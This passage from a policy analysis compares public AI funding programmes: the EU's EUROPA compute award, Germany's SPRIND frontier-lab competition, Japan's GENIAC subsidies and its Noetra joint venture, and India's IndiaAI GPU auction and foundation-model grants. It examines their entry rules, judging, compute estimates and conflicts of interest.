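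A high minimum also makes the finished model expensive to use. At one byte per parameter, a common compressed format, 500 billion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so a user would need at least seven of them just to load the model. The Commission wants small companies and public offices to benefit, and most will have to pay someone else to run it. (Domyn could help by training smaller models on EUROPA's answers, which is a common way to pass on some of a large model's ability.)

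The size requirement was also loosely worded. In Cineca's summary it is at least 400 billion parameters, but on the Commission's launch page it is a "computational capacity equivalent to" that number. There is no standard conversion between parameters and computational capacity. A bidder with a smaller but more heavily trained model could have argued that it met the Commission's version, and it's unclear whether the judges would have agreed.

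A better rule would test performance and release the computing time in steps. The winner could first use perhaps a tenth of the award to train a small version of its design and forecast how the full model will perform. It would get the rest if independent tests of the small version supported the forecast. Developers do such small runs anyway, so this would add little delay, and the Commission would have some evidence before it committed most of the award.

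### Who could get past the entry rules

The track-record rule is easier to defend, because a contest with one winner has no second team to fall back on, and judges who choose from proposals need some evidence that the applicant can do the work. Domyn appeared to have such a record. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists two earlier Domyn models above the threshold, Colosseum-355B and the 263-billion-parameter Domyn-Large. Cineca's summary doesn't specify whether an applicant had to have trained such models from scratch. Naver Cloud lost its place in South Korea's contest over a question of this kind.

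But the rule favoured companies that had already found compute elsewhere, because training a 100-billion-parameter model takes a great deal of compute, which the award was supposed to provide. None of the winners of the first challenge appears to have reached 100 billion parameters by the deadline, so the EU's small contest did not prepare anyone to lead a bid in its large one. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* encouraged small firms to enter, though few of them can have had much chance. It mentioned a track record but not the 100-billion threshold.

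Multiverse is the hardest case for the record requirement. It calls Quasar its first large model release, so it would probably have struggled to show the required record in April 2026. In September it announced that Quasar had scored 43 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of every other European model at the time. Judges in April couldn't have known how well the model would perform, and Multiverse might also have failed the language requirement, because Quasar supports only English and Spanish. Still, a strict record requirement can exclude a company just before it becomes one of the best candidates. If a second contest split the same total award between a small qualifying round and a large final, a newcomer could build its record inside the programme.

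### SPRIND pays for different ideas

SPRIND, which the German government founded in 2019 to fund risky inventions, wants three new European labs built on methods that could replace today's. It has rejected the idea of a large conventional model. Jano Costard, who runs its competitions, argued in SPRIND (2026) that a European lab that copies what the leaders did five years ago will end up five years behind them.

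SPRIND announced the programme in December 2025, took applications from 30 April to 1 June 2026 and named ten teams on 17 July. Each team had to propose an approach with the potential for at least a tenfold improvement in one important measure, such as the energy or data a model needs. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* lists what the agency would not fund, including copies of established models, small efficiency gains and plans that rely mainly on scale. Based on the Commission's description, EUROPA's proposal would have had difficulty meeting these criteria.

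The competition runs for 24 months and gets more expensive per team as it goes on:

| Stage | Length | Teams | Maximum per team | What the teams should produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 months | 10 | €3 million | First technical evidence for the idea |
| 2 | 8 months | 6 | €8 million | Reliable engineering and proof that the method improves with scale |
| 3 | 9 months | 3 | €15.5 million | A working prototype, applications in testing and papers for investors |

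The three stages total €124.5 million, almost the whole budget. A team that reaches the end can receive €26.5 million, or about $30 million. That is slightly more than the estimated market value of EUROPA's computing time, and the team can also spend it on salaries, data or equipment. SPRIND takes no shares in return.

Cash suits this contest because the teams' needs differ so much. Ontic Labs, a Tübingen start-up, is working on AI for physical machines, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Wieland Brendel co-founds Ontic Labs* (2026). Other teams are developing systems that learn continuously, forecast from live sensor data or automate scientific research. Another is training a model on the weights of other neural networks instead of text. A fixed allocation on a supercomputer would be too large for some of these projects, and others need a different kind of machine.

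The first stage is a limited test, though. A team that spent its entire €3 million renting chips would get at most about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of EUROPA's award. Many ideas that look much better in small models lose their advantage in large ones, and seven months with that budget may not be enough to find out which ones will keep it. To address this, SPRIND asks for evidence about scale in Stage 2, but it will have dropped four teams by then.

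### How the jury can compare ten different projects

South Korea's contestants all build language models and are scored on the same tests, but SPRIND's jury has no common benchmark for entries as different as a robot controller and a system that reads factory sensors. Because teams can't tune their work to a shared test, the contest avoids the kind of arguments over index scores that followed Motif's elimination, but the jury is left with wide discretion. SPRIND could limit that discretion by agreeing on a measurable goal with each team at the start of a stage and publishing whether the team met it.

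SPRIND has been more open about its judges than the Commission or the Korean ministry. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI* names all ten, among them Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning professor at Cambridge, and Philipp Herzig, the chief technology officer of the software company SAP. Another judge, Johannes Otterbach, is also SPRIND's investment adviser and helped start the competition. His one vote in ten is unlikely to decide much, but any knowledge he has of the agency's preferences may give him more influence than his vote alone.

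The agency is less open about the applicants. It says they came from more than 30 countries but gives no total. It has named eight of the chosen teams: Feyer, Paradigma, UMA, Continuous Intelligence, Ontic Labs, After Labs, Aionic Labs and Weight Space Labs. The other two are working in secret. A start-up may have good commercial reasons to hide its idea, but a team that receives up to €3 million in public money should at least be named.

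Three of the ten teams come from Germany, two each from Britain, France and Switzerland, and one from Italy, so the German government is paying for most of them to work abroad. The four British and Swiss teams are from outside the EU and could not have applied on their own to the EU's Frontier challenge. SPRIND accepts teams from more countries, which allowed it to include spin-outs from Oxford and ETH Zurich. In a contest for unusual ideas, that seems worth more than keeping the money in Germany.

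All ten teams were still working in late November 2026, according to SPRIND. The first stage ends in February 2027, the same month South Korea expects to choose its finalists.

### The billion-euro round

€26.5 million is not enough to fund a frontier lab, so SPRIND plans for each of the three finalists to raise €1 billion from private and public investors in autumn 2028. The combined €3 billion would be separate from the competition's budget and 24 times as large. SPRIND offers help with finding investors and preparing the documents, but it has not promised the money.

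Such rounds are possible in Europe. SPRIND points to AMI Labs in Paris, which raised more than $1 billion, and to Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion and $650 million. But these companies had very well-known founders. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, started AMI Labs, and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, started Ineffable. Investors backed their reputations before seeing a product. SPRIND's finalists will need to persuade investors with results instead, and three of them will be looking for money at the same time.

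Otterbach wants the labs to stay majority European-owned. It is unclear how SPRIND could ensure that, because its funding gives it no shares and therefore no vote when a team takes foreign investment or sells itself. The Next Web notes that American companies bought DeepMind and the Finnish developer Silo AI. Requiring teams to repay the grant after a foreign takeover would give SPRIND some protection, but it could also deter investors, from whom each finalist needs €1 billion.

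## Japan's repeated calls and its state-backed joint venture

Japan's economy ministry plans to put about €5 billion into the work of one company, Noetra, whose core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. That is about five times the €1 billion that SPRIND hopes each of its finalists will raise in 2028. The ministry had already spent two years giving short-term subsidies to dozens of developers, and it still does. It runs these smaller awards and the Noetra award through the same funding agency.

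### Short subsidies for many teams

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) started GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, in February 2024 with its funding agency, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO). Every eight to ten months they choose a new group of projects and subsidise the computing power that each one uses. METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) gives the dates:

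| Cycle | Development period | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February to August 2024 | Turing, among others |
| 2 | October 2024 to April 2025 | 19 teams at the results event, including Preferred Networks, Ubitus, Ricoh and Turing |
| 3 | August 2025 to March 2026 | Rakuten and Turing, among others |
| 4 | Fiscal 2026 (to March 2027) | 16 projects |

The third call was open for eight weeks, from 14 March to 8 May 2025, according to NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」に係る公募要領* (2025). Winners learned of their selection in July and began work in August.

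The early sums were small. In slides from 2024, METI listed 29 billion yen in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2023 to speed up AI development. This covered both the compute subsidies and trials connecting developers with owners of useful data. The same budget included 156.6 billion yen for building AI computing capacity in Japan.

Ubitus, a cloud company, received 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips for six months to develop a 405-billion-parameter model for tourism. Under the earlier assumptions, that is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice one of the EU's 2024 prizes and about a ninth of what 1,000 B200s supply in the same time. It is enough to train a model of that size from scratch on only about 660 billion tokens, which is far too few. The project presumably makes sense only as further training of an existing model, an approach South Korea's originality rule would have disqualified.

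GENIAC doesn't eliminate teams between rounds, and nobody has to lose in public. A team that misses one call can try again within a year. Turing, a self-driving start-up, won awards in each of the first three cycles and a fourth in May 2026, under a new call for robot models (Washinmura's *Turing Selected for Research and Development of Robot Foundational Models (GENIAC)* (2026) carries the company's announcement). The four awards could mean that Turing keeps producing good results, or that it has become good at applying. The ministry could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing each returning team's earlier targets next to its results.

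Results are hard to compare across teams because no single test could rank a driving model against one for drug discovery. The second cycle covered cars, drugs, animation, food and tourism as well as general-purpose models, according to GENIAC. At the end of the cycle, the teams presented their work at an event, together with the large cloud companies that had supplied the chips (GENIAC lists all 19).

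Among the language-model projects, the internet company Rakuten set out in the third cycle to build a lightweight Japanese mixture-of-experts model with open weights and a memory for long interactions, according to RCR Wireless News' *Rakuten gets involved in Japanese gen AI initiative*. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company that took part in the second cycle, trains its PLaMo models from scratch. The company may prove GENIAC's most important participant, because the head of PLaMo development and some of his engineers are now moving to the large project.

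### Why the ministry wanted one large model

METI (2025) still saw Japan's best chance in data from factories and other workplaces, which favours specialised models. But it added that Japan also needed to be able to build a general-purpose model, both for national security and for its capacity to innovate.

NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, the basic plan for the large project, has the fullest argument. NEDO argued that Japanese developers build their specialised models on foreign ones, so a foreign company's business strategy or its country's energy supply could determine how efficient Japanese AI is. It also argued that factories need a model they can safely train on confidential data, and it doubted that any private Japanese company could buy enough GPUs on its own.

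A manufacturer can already train an open-weight foreign model on its own servers without sending data to anyone, which weakens the confidential-data argument for a domestic model. Control over future versions is a stronger argument, as it is in South Korea.

The argument about cost also needs some correction, because at least one Japanese company can evidently afford the chips. The Daily Star's *Japan plans $19 billion domestic AI project*, based on the first report in the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, put SoftBank's own planned spending on AI data centres at 2 trillion yen, twice the government's contribution. A better reason for public funding is that SoftBank would find it much harder to earn money from a model that its competitors may also use than from a data centre, which it can rent out.

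METI also presents the project as climate policy. Its evaluation plan, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026), sets a target of contributing to a cut of about 60 million tonnes of CO₂ in 2035. Officials multiplied Japan's emissions from industry (340 million tonnes), transport (190 million) and buildings (310 million) by the cuts they expect from AI in each sector (9.6%, 4.0% and 6.8%). The arithmetic is right, but the estimate covers every use of AI in those sectors, whoever built the model, so it provides almost no evidence of how much this project would cut emissions.

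Reports of the project's ambition vary. Sources told Jiji Press in April that the new company aimed to overtake American and Chinese firms, while Asia Times reported in July that it did not intend to compete with OpenAI or other developers of advanced general-purpose models. METI's evaluation plan is more modest than either. The first step is a model with the same basic performance as the open models that Japanese companies commonly use, and only then does the work turn to robots, factories and self-driving vehicles. ("Physical AI" is the ministry's term for this, and "multimodal" means that a model handles images, video and sound as well as text.)

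### A call with room for one winner

On 21 December 2025, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Eyes 1-T.-Yen Aid for Domestic AI Development* that the government would provide about 1 trillion yen over five years. It said the likely applicant was a company not yet established, which would have investment from more than ten Japanese companies, including SoftBank, and engineers from SoftBank, Preferred Networks and elsewhere.

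NEDO opened the call three months later, on 24 March 2026. The conditions are in NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026):

- Applicants had to bid for the whole project, including both a development track and a research track. NEDO accepted no partial bids.
- A proposal could ask for up to 383.4 billion yen for fiscal 2026. METI's budget for the year was 387.3 billion, so one full bid would use 99% of it.
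- Outside judges would apply seven criteria: fit with the plan, performance targets, feasibility, experience and organisation, openness to talented developers from elsewhere, a route to practical use, and publication of results.
- The judging was closed, and NEDO would not answer questions about its progress. Losing applicants would receive the reasons privately.

The deadline was 22 April, which gave applicants 29 days. GENIAC's third call had allowed 55 days for far smaller awards. On 12 April, Jiji Press' *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI* reported that SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda had established the company and each held more than 10% of it.

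The call was formally a single-winner challenge, but in practice it looks close to a direct award, since a rival would have had only a month to line up experienced model developers, a research partner and a plan for up to 383.4 billion yen in spending. In the ministry's defense, rivals could also read the December reports, and companies are unlikely to form an alliance of this size without some sign that the money will be there. But if the ministry wanted a real contest, it could have published draft rules in December and left the call open through the spring.

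Six judges met on 3 June. NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」採択審査委員会委員一覧* lists them and their employers. Four work in universities or public research bodies, one at McKinsey and one at Microsoft Japan. One of the four, the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, is also an executive at the insurer SOMPO. NEDO had shown prospective judges a summary of the applications and asked them to declare conflicts of interest. Even so, a Microsoft employee was an odd choice to help pick a domestic alternative, because Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI and sells AI services in Japan.

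On 30 June METI announced that the company, by then renamed Noetra, had won together with the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research body. The process took 14 weeks. NEDO doesn't appear to have said how many others applied. That number matters more here than it would for GENIAC, because without it outsiders can't tell whether the judges compared Noetra with any other applicant.

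### Who owns and runs Noetra

Noetra has 44 investors, and its four core members together hold more than 40%. The other investors include Fujitsu, Hitachi, the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, Japan's three largest banks, Rakuten, Preferred Networks and the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, according to the July 2026 joint announcement by Noetra and the core members.

The chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, calls the venture a "last chance" for Japan (Stan (2026), in *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*). He previously ran SB Intuitions, the SoftBank subsidiary that completed Sarashina, a 460-billion-parameter model, according to SoftBank's *Interview with Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development*. Daisuke Okanohara, the chief executive of Preferred Networks, leads model development. He is also a technical director of AIST's research track, according to Preferred Networks'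 *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026). His dual role should help research reach the model quickly, but it also makes the researchers less likely to tell the developers that they have chosen the wrong design.

Japan commissions the research, whereas South Korea intends to buy shares in the developer of its own concentrated project. NEDO keeps the intellectual property from the development track because it wants the model to serve as shared infrastructure rather than as one company's exclusive product. Under the normal rule for Japanese public research, which still covers the research track, the contractor could have kept the intellectual property.

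Noetra will release trained weights within Japan during the project, according to NEDO's summary of the winning proposal, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*. METI wants at least one model a year. If only Japanese businesses can obtain the weights, the models will not be open-weight in the usual sense, and it is unclear how NEDO would stop copies from spreading abroad.

### The chips come in 2028

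Noetra plans to install about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, nearly three times the number in South Korea's plan. The site is Sakai, near Osaka, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026). Construction should start in April 2027, and the machine should start running in June 2028.

At the chip speed and utilisation assumed earlier, the cluster would supply about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. It could provide all the compute in Ubitus's six-month award in ten hours, and the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra in about eight months. But if frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will use about 17 times as much as Astra by the time the cluster opens. That would be a serious problem for a company trying to beat OpenAI, though it matters less for one that is building models for robots, where good factory data may be scarcer than chips.

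The model schedule starts well before the cluster does:

| Target | Model |
|---|---|
| From fiscal 2026 | A reasoning model with strong Japanese |
| By fiscal 2028 | A model that handles text, images, video and sound together |
| Fiscal 2030 | A model that understands space and physical properties |

Noetra will therefore train its first models on machines that other operators in Japan already run. Those models will be weak evidence of how well the team can use 27,500 chips at once.

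METI has planned quarterly check-ins and regular reviews by outside experts, who can recommend changing or stopping the work. It also intends to publish the review results, except confidential material. This approach is better than South Korea's fixed target of 95% of the best models' performance, because the experts can update the benchmarks every year. However, Noetra's first contract runs to the end of March 2028, so NEDO must decide on renewal three months before the cluster starts. By then the state will probably have paid for much of the hardware, and no second team will be ready to take it over.

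### SoftBank's place and the developers outside

*Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026), an analysis by the market research firm IDC, opens under the heading "A Sovereignty Built on Dependence". The Japanese version estimates that the cluster will have at least 30 times the theoretical AI performance of ABCI 3.0, AIST's current machine. It rejects both the praise for an "all-Japan" project and the complaint that the project depends on one company, presumably Nvidia. IDC thinks the project should be judged by what Japan builds with the cluster.

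Noetra's dependence on SoftBank deserves as much scrutiny. SoftBank is a core shareholder, Noetra's chief executive and some of its engineers come from SoftBank, and SoftBank's president has promised to supply AI infrastructure. SoftBank's parent group is also one of OpenAI's largest investors. None of this is improper, and an investor in OpenAI may understand better than most what a competitive model requires. But Noetra could use public money to pay one of its own shareholders for computing time. South Korea had a similar problem when SK Telecom and Naver leased chips to a contest they had entered. NEDO should publish what Noetra pays SoftBank and compare it with the market price.

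The alliance includes many large companies but few of GENIAC's developers. The July announcement names 42 of the 44 investors. Of the 19 teams at the second cycle's results event, only Preferred Networks is on that list. Turing, Stockmark, ABEJA and Woven by Toyota are not on it, nor is the telecoms group NTT, which develops its own language models. Some of these companies may have preferred to stay independent, and all of them should be able to use the model's weights. But they will have to either build on a model whose design their competitors control or compete with it.

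NEDO's criteria partly addressed this concern. The judges had to consider whether developers from other organisations could join, including after the project had started, and applicants earned extra points for giving smaller companies an important role as direct contractors. NEDO could easily check each year how much Noetra recruits from outside its shareholders, and include the figure in its review.

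### The small awards continue

METI chose the 16 projects for GENIAC's fourth cycle on 4 June 2026, less than four weeks before it announced Noetra's selection. METI says GENIAC has also expanded this fiscal year to cover robot models and methods for preparing industrial data for AI. On 17 July, GENIAC's data teams met with members of the large project, now called FRONTia, to look for ways to work together (GENIAC (2026)).

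One of the new awards went to SoftBank again. In September, SB Intuitions' *製造現場を自動化するロボット向けのVLA基盤モデルおよび遠隔支援システムの開発が、経済産業省とNEDOが推進する国家プロジェクトGENIACに採択* (2026) announced a project for two-armed factory robots. The company will train a model on about 10,000 hours of manufacturing data and add a system that predicts when a robot is about to fail, so that a person can step in remotely. The project is narrower and closer to a product than Noetra's work, so the two need not overlap much. NEDO's rules for the large project guard against duplicate funding and excessive concentration, but they define both by researcher or research group. A corporate group could therefore comply while benefiting from both programmes through different subsidiaries.

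Noetra is meant to supply a general model that GENIAC's teams adapt for particular industries. METI's target is that by fiscal 2030, at least 80% of Japanese companies deploying physical AI with a certain level of state support will use the large project's model, either as a base or as a source of synthetic training data. The ministry could reach that figure by requiring supported companies to use the model, even if they would rather build on something else. Counting the companies that choose it without a subsidy would be a much better test.

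## India's open call for subsidised GPUs

India's government rents most of its AI computing power from private companies. In March 2024 the cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme. Data centres bid to supply GPU time, and the mission pays part of each user's bill. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can all apply. A separate call in 2025 for developers of foundation models drew 506 proposals. Although few programmes have been as open to applicants, a single start-up, Sarvam AI, held 93% of the mission's allocated GPUs in mid-2025.

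### An auction for GPU time

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) invited bids from suppliers in August 2024 and received 19. Ten passed a technical review, and officials opened their price offers on 22 January 2025. Bidders could supply each type of chip only by matching the lowest offer for it. MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) lists the lowest six-month price for the SXM version of the H100, which Sarvam later received, as 139 rupees an hour, against a market price of 400.50. The mission also covers up to 40% of the bill, which can reduce the user's price to about 83 rupees an hour, or a little under a dollar.

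Based on the table's market prices, the auction saved users nearly five times as much as the subsidy did, but those prices look unreliable. The same table lists a server with eight H100s at 10,264.61 rupees an hour, or 1,283 per chip, more than three times its market price for a single H100. South Korea is a better comparison. India's lowest price for a B200 in May 2025 was 323 rupees (about $3.70) an hour before any subsidy, according to the personal website veda.ng. That is roughly half of what the Korean ministry's rental figures imply.

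Officials usually advertise a rate of 65 rupees, an average across strong and weak chips. An H100 cost users 92 rupees in July 2025, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*.

The number of GPUs on offer grew from about 18,000 in January 2025 to 34,333 in May, according to the government digital agency NeGD (2025), and 38,231 by March 2026. These totals count chips that suppliers promised, some of which took time to arrive. Around June 2025, Cyfuture, the lowest bidder in every category it had entered in the second round, had installed 4% of its chips. Another supplier, NxtGen, had installed 51%.

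Far fewer chips were in use. veda.ng repeats figures that The Economic Times found in a letter to suppliers from IndiaAI, the agency that runs the mission. The suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs. IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to users, who were using 7,418, or 22% of the GPUs committed.

Demand was still weak in October 2026, when a senior official said there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports two remedies. Suppliers may sell capacity abroad at commercial rates. In the next round, for 10,000 GPUs, the state will itself buy five years of GPU time and give it out as people apply.

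This protects the suppliers, but taxpayers will pay for any chips that sit idle. An official gave example prices of 57 rupees an hour for an Intel chip and 168 for an AMD chip. At those rates, 10,000 GPUs for five years would cost 25 billion or 74 billion rupees. The mission's compute budget is 45.6 billion, according to Magzter's *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute*. The ministry will have to buy mostly cheap chips, buy fewer hours or find more money.

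### How the call worked

MeitY opened the rolling call for foundation models on 30 January 2025. Each month, experts from IndiaAI would take up to a month to judge the proposals received by the 15th, first come, first served, and would stop once they had chosen enough (IndiaAI's *Information Webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models*). The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that a technical and legal committee would evaluate the first batch (Daily Excelsior). IndiaAI doesn't appear to have published the judges' names or scores.

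According to the call's terms, printed in the newspaper Janmabhumi, the judges would consider the team, its technical approach and data, its timetable, the proposed uses, ethics, the potential to grow, and finances. The terms gave no weights for these seven criteria. Applicants were asked to follow industry benchmarks, but the terms named no test or minimum score, so they provide no agreed standard for judging the finished models.

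The winners would receive grants or computing credits as they reached milestones, and IndiaAI might later buy shares. Winners would keep the intellectual property, while the government would get a permanent licence for public use. The terms did not require winners to publish their models.

The first deadline brought in 67 proposals. By the time the call closed on 30 April there were 506, according to IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models*, of which 43 were for large language models (The Bridge Chronicle's *India AI Mission*). The government announced the first twelve winners in three steps, and Entrepreneur India's *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders* (2025) names the last eight:

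| Announced | Team | Proposal | Published support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2025 | Sarvam AI | A large language model for Indian languages | 4,096 GPUs for six months, costing 2.47 billion rupees |
| 30 May 2025 | Soket AI | An open model with 120 billion parameters | None found; it wanted 2,000 GPUs |
| 30 May 2025 | Gnani AI | A voice model with 14 billion parameters | None found |
| 30 May 2025 | Gan AI | A multilingual model with 70 billion parameters, for speech | None found |
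| 19 September 2025 | BharatGen | Models with up to 1 trillion parameters | About 13,640 GPUs for a year; 9.89 billion rupees |
| 19 September 2025 | Fractal Analytics, Tech Mahindra, Avataar AI, Zeinteiq, Genloop, NeuroDX and Shodh AI | Various | About 5.1 billion rupees between them |

A rolling call lets a good team start early, but the judges never compare all the applicants. *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*, from Indian Startup News, reports that Sarvam competed against the first 67 proposals. The government announced its selection four days before the call closed, and the other 439 proposals played no part in that decision. Later applicants could still receive large awards, though, and BharatGen received the largest one five months later.

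### Sarvam's award

Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, got its 4,096 H100s from Yotta, one of the mission's suppliers. Over six months, they provide about 17.7 million GPU-hours. Under the assumptions used for other programmes, that is roughly 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice as much as 1,000 B200s would supply in the same period. This is enough to train a model with 105 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, even if the model used every parameter for every token.

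Sources disagree on how much of this the state paid for. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* puts the subsidy at 987 million rupees, the usual 40% of the bill, although its headline describes a full subsidy for model developers. *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution*, published by the government's press office (PIB) in February 2026, counts the entire 2.47 billion rupees as financial and computing support. The two figures differ by about $17 million.

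The state's expected shareholding fits a full subsidy better than a 40% one. Sarvam issued the government debentures (loans that must later turn into shares) in return for the compute. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported in June 2026 that these would become 1% to 2% of the company, in a funding round that valued it at $1.5 billion. That would make the stake worth $15 million to $30 million, while the 40% subsidy was worth about $11 million and the full bill about $28 million. A 40% subsidy could also have led to a stake of this size if the government received its shares at a discount, and only the contract would show which explanation is right.

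Taking shares is fairer to taxpayers than a plain grant, and 1% or 2% is too little to control the company. But IndiaAI will then own part of one developer while deciding how much compute that developer's rivals receive. Before any conversion, some investors had raised a related worry about conflicts with private investors and taxpayers, according to *MeitY may seek equity in exchange for subsidised GPU access*.

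Sarvam had asked for six months to build its model (Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI Will Build India's First Indigenous AI Foundational model*). It was somewhat late, launching two large models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, in February 2026, ten months after its selection. The larger model is slightly smaller than the 120-billion-parameter model that was planned, according to veda.ng. Sarvam had promised to release its work under open-source licences (TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam's Open Source Leap in AI*), which goes further than the call required.

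The government has treated Sarvam as a national champion. In its February note, the press office reported that Amit Shah, a cabinet minister, had described the company as proof that the future belongs to India. The office also listed Sarvam's work for the national identity authority and two state governments.

That status brought closer scrutiny in November 2026, when Sarvam began selling access to other developers' open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Critics asked whether a company that receives public support for a domestic model should do this. The government denied any misuse and said its aid was for model development, which it treats as separate from Sarvam's commercial services. According to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, Sarvam said it runs the service on GPUs bought with private money.

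Sarvam's answer addresses the chips but only part of the complaint, because a company that gets its training compute from the state can spend more of its own money on other things. Any subsidy has that effect, though, and the call did not forbid other business. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, call the questions legitimate but put more of the blame on policy. They argue that India has backed selected companies without building the wider industry those companies would need.

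### BharatGen and the slower winners

BharatGen is a non-profit consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, a public university. It received 9.89 billion of the roughly 15 billion rupees announced in September 2025, according to Business Today's *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1500 cr boost* (2025). It had a limited track record for an award of that size. Earlier that year it had released Param-1, a model in English and Hindi with 2.9 billion parameters. Training Param-1 on 5 trillion tokens took about 9 × 10²² FLOP, less than 0.5% of the computing power Sarvam's award could supply. BharatGen now proposed a model over 300 times larger than Param-1.

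The size of its GPU allocation is uncertain too. *BharatGen tops Indian AI funding with Rs 9.88 billion government support* reports 13,642 Nvidia GPUs for a year. If they were all H100s, they would supply about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly seven times Sarvam's award. But BharatGen's entire grant would then come to 83 rupees per GPU-hour, while the cheapest version of the H100 cost 100 rupees an hour on a one-year lease in the first auction. The total probably includes cheaper chips or chips that BharatGen has for only part of the year, unless someone else is paying the difference.

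BharatGen may also have had to wait for its GPUs. Its executive vice president, Rishi Bal, acknowledged delays in GPU supply, according to Convergence Now's *IndiaAI Names 8 Partners to Build Foundation AI Models*. IndiaAI's letter lists 12,638 GPUs assigned to all users, which is fewer than BharatGen's award alone. The letter may predate the award or leave out model developers, but the gap could also mean that many of BharatGen's chips had yet to arrive.

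The IT ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, had said the money would cover one year of work on models with about a trillion parameters (SMEStreet's *BharatGen receives ₹988.6 crore to build India's AI models*). In July 2026, ten months into that year, Vaishnaw described BharatGen's multilingual models to parliament but did not give their size. By then the government was backing 20 model proposals, and developers had released five of the models, according to Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*.

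Smaller projects have also released models. Avataar launched a 14-billion-parameter video model in June 2026 (The Pioneer's *India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026)). On 26 November, 18 months after the first four selections, Chariot released a language model and a speech model that it had trained from scratch. Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes Chariot as one of the first four teams, so it is presumably Gan or Soket under a new name.

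### Competition for entry, and for chips

Sarvam had received 4,096 of the 4,423 GPUs allocated by mid-2025. The 93% figure comes from *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, a news report that survives as a forum post. Sarvam also had 88% of the subsidies paid out. If those shares had lasted, it would be hard to call the scheme a real competition.

They didn't last, because the figures date from a time when Sarvam had its chips and most other model developers did not. BharatGen's award was four times as large in rupees. But the distribution stayed very unequal: BharatGen and Sarvam together account for about 70% of the model support with a published value. (The true share is lower, since the awards to Soket, Gnani and Gan are missing from the total.)

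An unequal split of GPUs can be the right result of a fair contest, because a 105-billion-parameter language model needs far more compute than a voice model, and equal shares might have left every team unable to train anything large. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), Hari Balaji of the consulting firm EY argued that India should concentrate its subsidised GPUs on "a few deserving players" because scale matters so much at the frontier. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, objected in the same article to allocating purely by order of application, which favours institutions that already have staff to write proposals. He would start with small allocations and give more to recipients that produce results.

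Sarvam's share probably didn't deprive other teams of chips, since it was less than a third of the 12,896 H100s in the first auction and most of the mission's GPUs later stood unused. Its advantage was more likely that it could start training while other applicants waited for a decision, which came nearly five months later for the eight winners announced in September.

Ordinary users face a different obstacle, a seven-day limit on leases. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, told Singh that the limit creates real risk for fine-tuning runs, and that founders want predictable access more than cheaper chips. This may help explain why start-ups complain about access while thousands of GPUs sit idle.

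Applicants therefore did compete for entry, with hundreds applying and several kinds of winners. It is much less clear whether they competed over the number of GPUs. IndiaAI asked applicants to justify their budgets, but its terms gave no rule for deciding whether a strong proposal should receive 500 GPUs or 5,000. South Korea's contest gave each second-stage team 768 GPUs, so its organisers had to justify only their choice of teams. IndiaAI must also justify the amounts, which it could do by publishing what each winner requested, what it received and which milestones released the payments.

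IndiaAI had received 4.0 billion rupees by 9 February 2026, according to veda.ng's account of a government reply to the upper house of Parliament. That was 3.9% of its five-year budget and less than half of what the government had promised BharatGen alone. The gap is partly because recipients are paid only as they reach milestones. The reply didn't break down spending by compute, models and the mission's other parts.

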